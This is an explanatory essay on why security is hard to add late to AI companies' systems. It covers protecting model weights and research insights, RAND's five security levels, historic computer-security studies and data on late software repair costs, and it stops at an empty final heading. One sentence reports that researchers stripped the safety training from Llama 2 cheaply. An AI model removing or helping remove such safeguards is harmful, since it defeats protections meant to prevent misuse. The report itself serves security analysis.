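# Why information security is hard to add to AI systems after they are built

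## What an AI company has to protect, and what adding security later means

Information security means protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from people who have no right to read, change or destroy it. For a company that develops advanced AI, this information includes its trained models, the methods for making them, and whatever its customers type in. Security specialists have long advised engineers to build protection in from the start, arguing that adding it to a finished system costs more and works less well.

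Ladish and Heim (2022), in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, gave AI developers this advice in one sentence: "Security is not a feature that's easy to tack on later." At the time, Jeffrey Ladish worked on the security team at the AI company Anthropic, and Lennart Heim worked on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI. They expected governments to target AI companies more and more, and they wanted the companies to lay secure foundations first. They gave little direct argument for the claim that security is hard to add later. They also did not think this was true of every protection, since in the same passage they recommended easy first steps such as up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password).

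Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, made the case more sharply in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that the leading American AI labs "treat security as an afterthought". He thought that protection against a determined government would probably take years to build, and that the US government would eventually demand it. A lab that had done little until then would lose much more research time adopting extreme measures than one that had tightened its rules gradually. Aschenbrenner was campaigning for a crash programme, and some of his evidence is anecdotal, but he gives more of the reasoning than Ladish and Heim did.

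### The things worth stealing

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in a large file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused on this file in *Securing AI Model Weights* because it is the product of nearly everything the developer has spent. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief can also remove the developer's safeguards. Ladish (2024) reported in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that his research group had removed the safety training from Meta's model Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

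Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. They include model designs, recipes for cleaning training data, and techniques for improving a model after its main training or running it cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, points out that between 2012 and 2023 such methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief can use a stolen insight to improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them only one working model.

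How quickly a thief can profit is less clear. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said that someone who steals a chipmaker's secrets still needs the means to build the hardware, while AI innovations are code that others can reuse rapidly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a training recipe is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief without them could sell it to someone better equipped.

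An AI company also has to protect its source code, which contains many of its insights. An intruder who can alter that code may gain a way into the systems that run it. Training data are harder to keep exclusive, because developers often collect them from public websites or buy them from brokers. The company also has to protect the clusters of specialised chips on which it trains and runs models, because they hold the weights while they are in use. Aschenbrenner warned that companies might neglect the clusters that serve customers, which also contain the weights. Protecting customer data (the questions, files and account details that users provide) raises much the same problems as at any other online service.

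### Why weights fit in a vault and insights do not

A company can keep its weights in one place because of their size and how people use them. The file for a leading model is terabytes in size, so copying it takes time and is easier to notice. Most people who work with a model only need to send it inputs and read its outputs, which they can do through a narrow software interface without access to the file.

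Suppose that a company limits the traffic leaving the machines that hold a two-terabyte model to one megabyte per second. Copying the model out would take about 23 days. A page describing a new training method would get through in a fraction of a second. (The experts whom RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits: some thought them very useful, others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.)

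According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, insights are spread across developers' hard drives, documentation, messages between colleagues and researchers' heads. Many employees need them to do their jobs, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in a phone call or at a party. RAND recommends, from the second of its five levels upward, that weights stay on servers and never on laptops. A rule like this could not cover ideas that researchers carry in their heads.

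Aschenbrenner was more hopeful. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need the working details of a given breakthrough, and he pointed to trading firms that keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think the problem is manageable. Their main remedy is similar to his. They propose compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each employee sees only the part their work requires.

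Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed a theft of this diffuse kind. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026) reports that prosecutors presented evidence that he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding pasted text from Google's source files into the notes program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of proof that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, and upheld those for theft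 of trade secrets. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but it got past the defences of a company with decades of investment in security.

### Attackers and the five security levels

Ding was an insider. Outside attackers range from hobbyists with a free weekend to state-level attackers, who have a government's money, staff and access. Ladish gives examples from the middle and the top of that range. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$, which he describes as not far from a group of teenagers, tricked people to get into the chipmaker Nvidia and stole source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. Chinese state hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter by first breaking into some of the less secure companies that worked on it.

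RAND turned this range into a scale. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at a model's weights. The list runs from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. The experts then judged how feasible each would be for attackers in five categories of capability. In one example from RAND's announcement, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five categories of attacker.

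| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access |
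| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A company gets much of SL1 from a reputable cloud provider and ordinary good practice, including least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs. SL2 consists mostly of doing the basics everywhere. At SL3, defenders have to assume that an attacker may already be inside, so they reduce the number of people who can access the weights and protect the weights with at least two independent barriers. SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware, and SL5 would disconnect stored weights from outside networks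 completely.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top two levels ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would stop anyone to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An SL3 rating is therefore approximate. Security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level, according to a Financial Times report that cites two people familiar with the matter and is summarised in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

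For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five classes of attacker and drew up a parallel set of levels with the help of 20 experts. They list 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include former employees, people who coax secrets out of researchers in conversation, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated several vectors, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems, as feasible even for the weakest attackers. A company may choose different levels for its two kinds of secret, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

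### What counts as adding security later

A security control is a technical or organisational safeguard, such as an access rule, encryption or a background check. Security culture consists of the shared habits and priorities that determine whether staff follow controls, ignore them or work around them. A company can have strong controls and a weak security culture. For example, it may encrypt every laptop while its researchers discuss unpublished methods at parties, as Aschenbrenner said researchers in San Francisco were doing.

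A retrofit adds a protection to a system or organisation that is already in use. Storing weights only on guarded servers from a lab's first day is an early design choice. But if a lab lets copies spread across laptops and cloud accounts for three years and then gathers them in, it is carrying out a retrofit. During those three years it carries security debt, which means known weaknesses left in place to deal with later.

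How hard it is to add security later depends on what has to change. Engineers may fix a single flaw or change a default setting in an afternoon. Changing the architecture, meaning how the parts of a system connect and trust one another, can force them to rewrite whatever depends on it. Retrofitting hardware and buildings takes construction work, and staff have to be persuaded to change their habits. The owner can do very little about a secret that someone has already copied.

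### Cost, strength and the wait

People who call security hard to add later may mean that the same control takes more money, labour or lost research time in a working company than it would have taken at the start. Aschenbrenner's remark about a standing start is a claim of this sort. Such a claim cannot be equally true of every control. In 2024 RAND named seven measures that labs should put first, including gathering the weights onto a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and hiring outsiders to attack the defences. Few companies had adopted them widely, and RAND judged that labs could achieve all seven within a year. These measures are therefore practical to add later, though they may have taken fewer resources to add earlier.

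A different claim is that protection added late is weaker, or that a company cannot add it at all. RAND notes that one forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine defeats careful protection of all the others. A company that centralises its weights late therefore has to find every copy first. Lead time, the time between deciding to have a protection and having it in working order, can also be long for secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers. The weights may therefore be stolen before a sound protection is ready.

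Some of the supposed evidence that security is hard to add later concerns a different difficulty. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", but that was equally true for a company that had planned for it from the start, because some of the necessary equipment did not yet exist. Showing that lateness is the obstacle requires comparing early adoption with late adoption.

The last claim is that, while the company waits for protection, it may suffer damage that it cannot undo. Staff cannot call back a copied file the way they can change a stolen password. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. This claim would hold even if retrofits were free and worked perfectly, since they would still come too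 late for anything already copied.

How much the loss matters depends on the secret. An insight keeps its value until others overtake or rediscover it, which may take weeks or years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this period its shelf life. Aschenbrenner conceded that the theft of GPT-4's weights would do little harm. He worried about insights, because methods under development in 2024 would go into much stronger models later, and he predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but outsiders have no good way to check the prediction because, as Ladish observes, most attacks by states never come to light.

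Measurements of repair costs and the histories of companies that rebuilt their security are relevant to the claim about cost. Design theory, experiments on finished AI software and expert estimates of lead times help to assess whether late protection is weaker or comes too late. The record of thefts and leaks and whatever can be learned about how long a stolen secret keeps its value help to assess the damage done before protection is in place.

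## Arguments from computer security: which protections resist being added late

The advice to build security in from the start dates back to at least 1972. That year, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share its large computers, and it asked a panel of ten specialists how to do this safely. The panel answered in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) that it could not be done safely with the machines then on sale. The panel also wrote that if a system's designers had left security out, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit".

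Guards, locked rooms and encrypted lines already kept outsiders away from the computers, so the panel worried about a "malicious user" who has an account, may write and run programs, and wants files above their clearance. Manufacturers had written their operating systems (the software that runs a computer and shares it among its users) for customers who made mistakes but meant no harm. The controls in those systems could therefore contain accidents but little else.

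### The reference monitor

The panel proposed a reference monitor, a part of the system that checks every attempt to use a program, a file or a device. It works from a large table, with a row for each user and program and a column for each thing they might want to use. Each cell lists what the row may do to the column, such as read it or change it. When a program tries to open a file, the monitor looks up the cell and allows or refuses the attempt. The panel set three requirements:

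- The system always invokes the monitor, so that no program can reach data by a route without a check.
- The monitor is tamper-proof, so that no user or program can alter it or its table.
- The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test all of it.

Meeting these requirements depends on the whole system. An engineer cannot confirm the first one by inspecting the existing checks, because the danger is that some check is missing. If 200 places in the code open files and 199 of them call the monitor, an attacker can use the one that doesn't. The requirements also depend on one another. Any program allowed to skip the check or alter the monitor becomes part of the protection and has to be verified too, so a few exceptions can make the protected core too big to verify.

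The panel used Honeywell's operating system GCOS III as its example. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system itself would have been a poor monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

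Engineers could not correct this in one place. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* explains that the operating system and its users shared many of the same service routines, and that on most machines a routine could not tell who had called it. The routine therefore could not check whether the caller was entitled to make the request. To supply that information, engineers would have had to change how the parts of the system called one another.

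Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave these ideas their best-known form in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which listed eight design principles. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the list grew out of five that Saltzer had drawn from his work on Multics, an early multi-user operating system. Two of the eight matter most for protections added late. The first is complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object and so restates the panel's first requirement. The second is least privilege, the rule of minimal access that RAND already expects at its lowest security level.

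Least privilege limits what an attacker gains by taking over any one account or program, but it can fail at a single point. If a backup program is allowed to read every disk, an attacker who controls it can do the same, even if the company has carefully restricted everyone else. Least privilege is also hard to apply to AI agents, because nobody can list in advance what access their tasks will need.

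### The case against "penetrate and patch"

The usual alternative was to hire a team to break into the system, repair the holes it found and send it in again, a practice security engineers came to call "penetrate and patch". The panel objected that such tests could prove that a hole existed but gave little evidence that a system was secure, since a better team might succeed where one had failed. In 1972 the panel knew of no team that had failed to break in.

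It also had a case to point to. After testers broke into one large system, the user and the manufacturer spent 10 to 15 person-years over six months making and testing more than 250 changes. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort. The panel estimated what four ways of dealing with an existing system would cost the owner, and what each would then cost an attacker:

| What the owner does | Cost to the owner, per system | Cost to break in |
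|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system as it is | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrites selected parts | $1.5 million to $2.5 million | $100,000 to $250,000 |
| Redesigns and rewrites the whole | $10 million | Panel expected no way in |

Half a million dollars of repairs raised the attacker's costs by only $5,000. Rewriting selected parts cost three to five times as much and raised the attacker's costs far more, although the panel was unsure that this was feasible. These are estimates from people who were asking the Air Force to fund a research programme, and nobody had yet built the system in the last row.

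The last row also supports early design less strongly than it appears to. The panel put a full redesign at about 110 percent of the cost of its plan to develop a secure prototype, so on its figures a late rebuild costs only slightly more than starting fresh. The owner loses mainly by paying for the system twice. The estimate also leaves out the effort of moving everyone's work to the new system, and according to the second volume, the Air Force could not feasibly have replaced all its computers even if secure ones had been available.

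Instead, the Air Force restricted what people could do. It bought separate computers for separate jobs, ran secret work at night with the outside terminals disconnected, and cleared all users of a system for the most secret material on it. The panel estimated that such measures cost about $100 million a year. They protected the data, so an organisation that can bear the inconvenience can still isolate a system it cannot retrofit.

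### Multics, which had security from the start

Multics allows a rough comparison because its designers made security a goal from the start, in 1965. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) looked back at an attack they had carried out on it for the Air Force. Honeywell, which sold the system, had rejected a proposal to improve its security because it considered the system secure enough already, and the Air Force wanted evidence that it was not.

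Designing Multics for security from the start did not make it safe from skilled attackers. Paul Karger and Roger Schell broke into it and planted a trap door, a hidden way around its controls, in the copy its developers worked on at MIT. Honeywell then unknowingly delivered the trap door to the Pentagon. It was harmless as written, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. They hinted at it in a 1974 report, but nobody found it for about another year.

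The original design of Multics made it easier to improve. Honeywell later added mandatory access controls, which enforce clearances regardless of what a file's owner wants, and Karger and Schell give much of the credit to that design. Other manufacturers added similar controls to systems with a less suitable structure, found the work awkward, and sold the controls as an option. Many application developers never learned that the option existed, so their programs did not allow for it. Honeywell shipped its controls to every customer, which forced developers to write programs that worked with them.

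Some early design choices kept protecting systems without further effort. A buffer overflow is an error in which overlong input overwrites neighbouring memory, often allowing an attacker to take control. The Multics operating system had almost none, because its programming language tracked the maximum length of each piece of text and its hardware prevented data from being run as a program. A company that wants to add length tracking late has to rewrite its code in another language.

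Engineers began rebuilding Multics around a small core that people could verify, the deepest change Karger and Schell had recommended, but the Air Force stopped funding its computer security work in August 1976 and the rebuild was never completed. This is weak evidence that the change was too difficult technically, since by Karger and Schell's account the work had been going well. They also report that other engineers later put such a core into a full commercial operating system for VAX computers while keeping it compatible with existing applications. Their comparison with other systems is informal, and they had a stake in the subject, since Schell had managed the programme that commissioned the 1972 study.

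### Adding checks to programs already in use

Programmers have nonetheless added authorisation checks to old programs, and in a few cases we know how long it took. *Retrofitting Legacy Code for Authorization Policy Enforcement* (Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha, 2006) describes work on the X server, which manages windows on many Unix and Linux computers. Its designers wanted programs to cooperate and did little to isolate them from each other. A user could copy text from a top-secret window and paste it into an unclassified one. Even an operating system that protected the underlying files well could not clearly detect this copying, so the checks had to go inside the X server.

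The US National Security Agency started adding them by hand in early 2003, and the work took about two years. In slides on his doctoral research, Ganapathy gives the same figure for a similar project on Linux. Both figures are elapsed time, and neither source lists how many people were involved.

Much of the difficulty of adding authorization checks late is deciding where they belong. In *Leveraging “Choice” to Automate Authorization Hook Placement*, Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy (2012) counted 9,133 operations in the X server that touch sensitive data structures. Only a small share of these need their own check, and programmers had no agreed definition of which, so they debated the question on mailing lists. Muthukumaran and colleagues date the proposal for the X server's checks to 2003 and their deployment to 2007. The next version added checks for kinds of object the earlier one had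 missed, including the "selection" objects that programs use for copying and pasting.

Placing fewer checks also has a drawback. If the program checks a user's rights only once, when it fetches an object, that check has to cover everything the program might do next. The user then needs permission to change an object just to look at it, which violates least privilege.

Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha tried to automate the search. They had the X server do something visible, such as open a window, and recorded which code ran. They then compared this with recordings of other actions, such as typing in a window. Code that ran only when a window opened was probably the code for opening windows. The comparison narrowed the search to about 15 functions for each operation, and a second tool inserted the checks. With a few hours of manual work they protected the window operations, and the finished program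 ran 2 percent slower on average.

The gap between two years and a few hours doesn't refute the design argument, because the researchers started from a list of 59 sensitive operations that the manual project had already drawn up, and they covered only those concerned with windows. Their method can also miss any route that did not run during a recording, and attackers look for such routes. Newer AI tools that can read and rewrite large programs should shorten the search further, but people will still have to agree on which actions need permission.

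### A million access grants

Companies face a similar search when they restrict their staff's access rights. A hypothetical start-up has 20 staff and 5 projects, and everyone can open everything. If one grant is one person's right to open one project, the company has 20 × 5 = 100 grants. Everyone works on all five projects, so every grant is in use, and the founders would gain little by restricting access.

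The company grows to 2,000 staff and 500 projects and keeps its open policy, so it now has 2,000 × 500 = 1,000,000 grants. If each person still works on about five projects, the company needs only 10,000 of them, or 1 percent. The number of useful grants has grown a hundredfold, while the total has grown ten-thousandfold. An intruder who steals one employee's password can now open all 500 projects, although the employee needs only about five. Much the same can happen with the folders of a shared code repository such as OpenAI's.

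A computer can delete the other 990,000 grants in moments, but choosing which grants to delete is hard because nobody recorded why each one existed. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 2,800 hours and would know too little about most of them to judge. Access logs help, but they show what people opened rather than what they need. An accountant may need a project only once a year for the audit, and an engineer may need one only when a system breaks down at night. Other people open projects out of curiosity.

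A quicker method is to have each of the 500 project leads name the 20 or so people who need access, and to remove everyone else's. If the leads overlook 5 percent of the people who need access, the company removes 500 grants by mistake. If each mistake leaves an employee waiting three hours and takes a colleague one hour to fix, the total is 2,000 hours, or one hour per member of staff.

A company can tolerate that average, but some mistakes will waste far more than four hours. An engineer may be locked out during an outage. An automatic job may lose access to its data and stop, possibly weeks before anyone notices. The company can catch many of these cases with a trial period in which the system allows every request but records the ones it would have refused.

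If the founders had closed each new project by default, their staff would have made the same 10,000 choices one at a time, as people joined projects and the reasons for each choice were obvious. They would also have spent the early years asking one another for permission when there was little to protect. A late change is therefore practical here, but it leads to mistakes, and for years before the change any stolen password gave access to everything.

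### Six layers, from single flaws to lost secrets

How hard it is to change part of a system late depends mostly on how many other things rely on that part and whether the owner controls those things. On that basis, protections fall into six layers, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to change.

| Layer | Example at an AI company | What a late change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Single flaws | A bug shows one customer another customer's conversation | Engineers correct the code and release an update |
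| Default settings | Every new folder of model weights is open to all staff | One new setting covers future folders; someone has to go through the old ones |
| Architecture | Training programs read weights directly from shared storage | Engineers put a checking service in between and alter every program that reads weights |
| Hardware and buildings | The chips in a data centre cannot keep weights encrypted during use | The company buys and installs new chips, or waits for a supplier to make them |
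| Staff habits | Researchers discuss unpublished methods in a company-wide chat | Managers persuade people to give up something useful, and repeat this with each new recruit |
| Secrets already exposed | An outsider has copied the weights | Nobody can retrieve the copy; the company can only protect its next model |

The 1972 panel argued that no number of repairs to individual flaws will make a system's architecture sound, and its own example of 250 changes supports this. Patches still help against attackers who know only the published flaws, and they remain the easiest protection to add late.

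Default settings can be hard to change once a product is in use. *The State of INFOSEC Education in Academia* describes a vendor with two types of computer, an older one that trusted every other machine on its network and a newer one that trusted none. When the vendor switched the older type to the safer setting, small businesses' computers could no longer communicate with one another, and the businesses did not know how to fix the problem. They complained so loudly that the vendor restored the old setting on those computers, though the newer type kept its safe setting.

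The order of the table is approximate. A company can change a habit in a week right after a scare, and even a small flaw in a chip's circuits belongs with hardware. The layers also affect one another. If every folder has been open for five years, staff will have come to rely on that access, so closing the folders means changing habits as well as a setting.

### Threats that designers could not foresee

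Early design can only protect so much, because even diligent designers do not know what their system will become or who will attack it. In the 1960s, computer makers thought it unrealistic that a customer would deliberately seize control of a machine, and for most of their customers they may have been right. Engineers who designed a company's file storage before AI agents existed could not have written sensible rules for those agents. Many designers who do foresee a threat still put features and speed first for economic reasons, as Ganapathy and colleagues acknowledge.

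The advocates of early design didn't have a complete method either. Saltzer and Schroeder admitted when they presented their principles that nobody yet knew how to systematically exclude flaws when building a large general-purpose system. Some retrofitting is therefore unavoidable. Anderson's panel also accepted this, and proposed spending $3.5 million to study one existing system and repair it if feasible, but warned that it had little hope.

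Early design can still make later changes easier by keeping the parts that are likely to change separate from the rest. *XACE Spec* describes an access-control extension for the X server that places a call at each sensitive point in the program and leaves the decision to a separate module. Finding those points took years, but when the rules change, programmers can replace the module without repeating the search.

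A narrow interface also makes protections easier to add later. The 1972 panel was much more hopeful about systems in which users could only submit queries to a database and could not write programs. It thought engineers could add a reference monitor to such a system on existing machines, provided that every query went through it. It warned that a trap door in the underlying software would still defeat the checks. An AI company can apply the same idea to its weights. If staff have always reached a model through one service, engineers can later add a check or a traffic limit there, whereas if hundreds of programs open the weights file directly, engineers first have to find and change every program.

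Designing for high security also has drawbacks. In the 1980s the US government rated commercial systems against a standard known as the Orange Book, and Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) describes the evaluations as slow and expensive for vendors. Schell had told a conference that 1980s techniques had produced software without bugs, but Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013) replies that such software was merely "too hard to patch". If that is right, a company that verifies too much of its system too early will struggle to change it when an unforeseen threat arrives. This is a practical reason to keep the verified core as small as the 1972 panel wanted.

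## Measurements: what it costs to repair software late

Fixing a single flaw is the easiest kind of late change. Even so, software engineers have taught for decades that a fault costs 10 to 100 times as much to fix after release as near the start of development. Security specialists often cite this figure to argue for early protection, but the data behind it are old and limited. Newer measurements show much smaller increases, but they cover only the time engineers spend on each repair, and nearly all of them stop before release.

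### Boehm's curve and its data

The figure comes mainly from Barry Boehm, an American software engineer who reported the effect in 1976 and drew it as a curve in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The curve covers the usual phases of a project: writing down what the program must do (the requirements), designing it, coding it, testing it and putting it to use. A mistake in the requirements becomes more expensive to correct with each phase that passes before someone notices it.

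The usual explanation is that later work builds on the mistake. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, describes a team a month from its deadline that has no time to write a separate printing module, so it attaches printing to the code that draws the screen. Three months later the product still hasn't shipped and users want better printing. By then the two functions are so entangled that separating them is slow and risky.

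Boehm later softened the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a repair after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive. They explained that they added "often" because the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems. The same year, McConnell kept his rule of thumb of 10 to 100 times. He also cited an estimate by Boehm and Philip Papaccio of 50 to 200 times for requirements mistakes that reach customers.

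Outsiders cannot check the original data because nobody published the individual measurements. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues found in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) that nearly every citation leads back to Boehm's book or his related papers. The book drew on large 1970s systems at IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and the defence contractor TRW. For two of the four companies, it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money. Programmers at the time still used punch cards and could not correct a program interactively.

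Other reports vary widely. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that fixing a fault after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as fixing it early, but they gave no raw figures. At a NASA centre, some kinds of minor fault took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Figures for a single phase can differ almost as much as the two ends of Boehm's curve. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) lists removal costs of 0.07 to 6.3 staff-hours per fault in design inspections.

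### Charts with no study behind them

Much of the apparent evidence that software faults become more expensive to repair over time is copied from other sources. A 2004 report on five NASA projects listed nine entries as evidence for this claim, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's entry rested on real project data. Four of the others were made-up examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and one gave no source.

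Laurent Bossavit, who has written a book on this kind of folklore, reports in *Diseased disciplines* that many authors misdescribe a chart by Robert Grady of Hewlett-Packard. The chart covered only faults that had already reached customers, and compared them by the phase in which they arose. These authors instead credit Grady with a 1999 chart in which a requirements fault costs more the later someone finds it. In an earlier article, apparently about the same study, Grady wrote that he had not recorded repair times accurately and would use averages from other studies.

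Another popular chart credits the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to the newsletter Computer Things, Bossavit searched exhaustively for the institute's study and concluded that there was none. *Rubric*, a set of notes on the claim, traces one version of the numbers from a textbook by Roger Pressman back to notes for a 1981 IBM course. In that version, correcting a fault costs 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release.

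Security organisations have repeated such numbers. A page by the security vendor Synopsys, *cost to fix bugs during each sdlc phase*, cites the IBM institute. MITRE's *A Collection of Information Security Community Standardization Activities and Initiatives* gives round figures of $100 for a fault that testers find and $1,000 for one that reaches users.

Engineers still believe the claim. In a small survey by Menzies and colleagues, the 16 professionals who answered on this point agreed with it more strongly than with any of ten other supposed laws of their field. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, a review of the Menzies paper, Wilson (2021) reports that he found the steep curve in all four textbooks he still owned and had taught it himself for over twenty years.

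The original claim may still be true, but because it has been copied badly, its popularity is poor evidence for it. Finding out whether it holds today requires new measurements.

### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues called the claim the delayed issue effect and tested it on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The projects came from 45 organisations in six countries and included banking systems, medical devices and aviation software. A typical team had about six people and finished in about two months. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers time their work with a stopwatch program. They also log every fault that survives the phase where it arose, and record the phase where they removed it.

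The researchers calculated the time for each repair like this:

time to fix a fault = working time logged for the task ÷ number of faults dealt with in the task

If three people inspect a design for 30 minutes, they use 90 minutes of working time. If they deal with nine faults in that time, they spend an average of 10 minutes on each. This figure covers noticing the fault, preparing a correction and checking it, but not interruptions.

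The table gives the median time in minutes. One fault in ten took longer than the figure in brackets. Integration testing checks whether parts that programmers wrote separately work together, and system testing checks the whole system.

| Where the fault arose | First review of that work | Code inspection | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 (42) | 13 (45) | 33 (95) | 24 (126) |
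| Design | 11 (37) | 9 (33) | 17 (75) | 13 (40) |
| Code | 10 (35) | 10 (32) | 14 (58) | 13 (47) |

Nearly all the differences between phases were too small or irregular to pass the researchers' statistical tests. The exception was faults from project planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in the first review and 24 minutes when developers first tested individual parts of the program. Menzies and colleagues reported finding no evidence of a delayed issue effect.

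This is strong evidence against a hundredfold rise in projects of this kind, but weaker evidence against a twofold or threefold one. The effect counted only if a late fix took longer than the fixes in all earlier phases put together. The median time to fix requirements faults was nearly twice as long in system testing as in the first review, and the slowest tenth took three times as long. Some of the compared groups may have had as few as 30 faults, and repair times varied so much that a real doubling could look like chance.

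Menzies and colleagues also described limits of their study. Their records stop at delivery, so they omit faults that customers or attackers found later. They did not separate severe faults from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation. They could not check particular kinds of project, because their largest subgroup had only 17 projects. The Team Software Process also encourages teams to find faults early, and the institute that developed it employed two of the four researchers.

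The researchers had no data from after delivery, but they said that older reports showed costs rising 40-fold or even 100-fold before delivery, and that their own projects showed no such rise. They did not claim that the effect never occurs. They thought it might persist in very large systems, or that better tools and shorter development cycles might have removed it.

### A smaller increase in the CESAW data

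A second set of records from the same institute does show an increase. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes logs of 61,817 tasks from 45 projects and a separate file of about 35,000 faults. The records come from *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows* (Nichols, McHale and colleagues, 2018), a study of whether tools that scan code for mistakes are worth using.

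One company in the study made safety-critical aviation software. Its median repair took 2.1 minutes when a programmer reviewed their own code, 3.4 minutes when colleagues inspected it and 10 minutes in testing. The rise was steeper for design faults, which took an average of 5 or 6 minutes to fix when engineers caught them in design reviews and inspections, 18 minutes in code inspection and 37 minutes in testing. Repairs in testing therefore took six to seven times as long as repairs in the design stage. For 1,000 design faults, that would add about 530 hours of repair work, or three months of one engineer's working time.

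Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a blog post by Derek Jones, uses 7,000 faults from the largest of these aviation projects. Jones counted the phases between each mistake and its discovery, and found that repair time grew roughly with the square root of that distance:

repair time ∝ √(phases between mistake and discovery)

Under this formula, a fault found four phases late takes twice as long to fix as a fault found one phase late. Jones simplified by treating all phases as equally far apart, but he expected a better model to show the same upward trend.

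Part of the difference from the Menzies result may come from what the researchers counted. Menzies and colleagues divided up whole sessions, including time spent reading code that turned out to be fine, while the aviation figures cover only the time logged against each fault. Adding the same overhead to quick and slow repairs shrinks the ratio between them. At another company in the CESAW records, counting the whole testing phase instead of only the logged time raises the figure for faults that a scanning tool found during final testing from 7 minutes each to 149.

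Even if faults found later do take longer to repair, the delay may not be the cause. A reader commenting on *Diseased disciplines* pointed out that faults that stay hidden for long tend to be in complicated code, where any repair takes longer. To isolate the effect of delay, researchers would have to compare equally difficult faults found at different times, and neither Menzies nor Jones could do that.

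Looking for faults early also takes work, but it can save more work than it takes. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) reports that scanning tools were consistently cost-effective, because early repairs took little work and reduced the total effort. At two companies, the tools removed an estimated 11 or 12 percent, approximately, of the faults that would otherwise have been missed, a modest gain. At the company that ran its tool only in final testing, quality improved but total effort rose.

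### Security flaws and borrowed ratios

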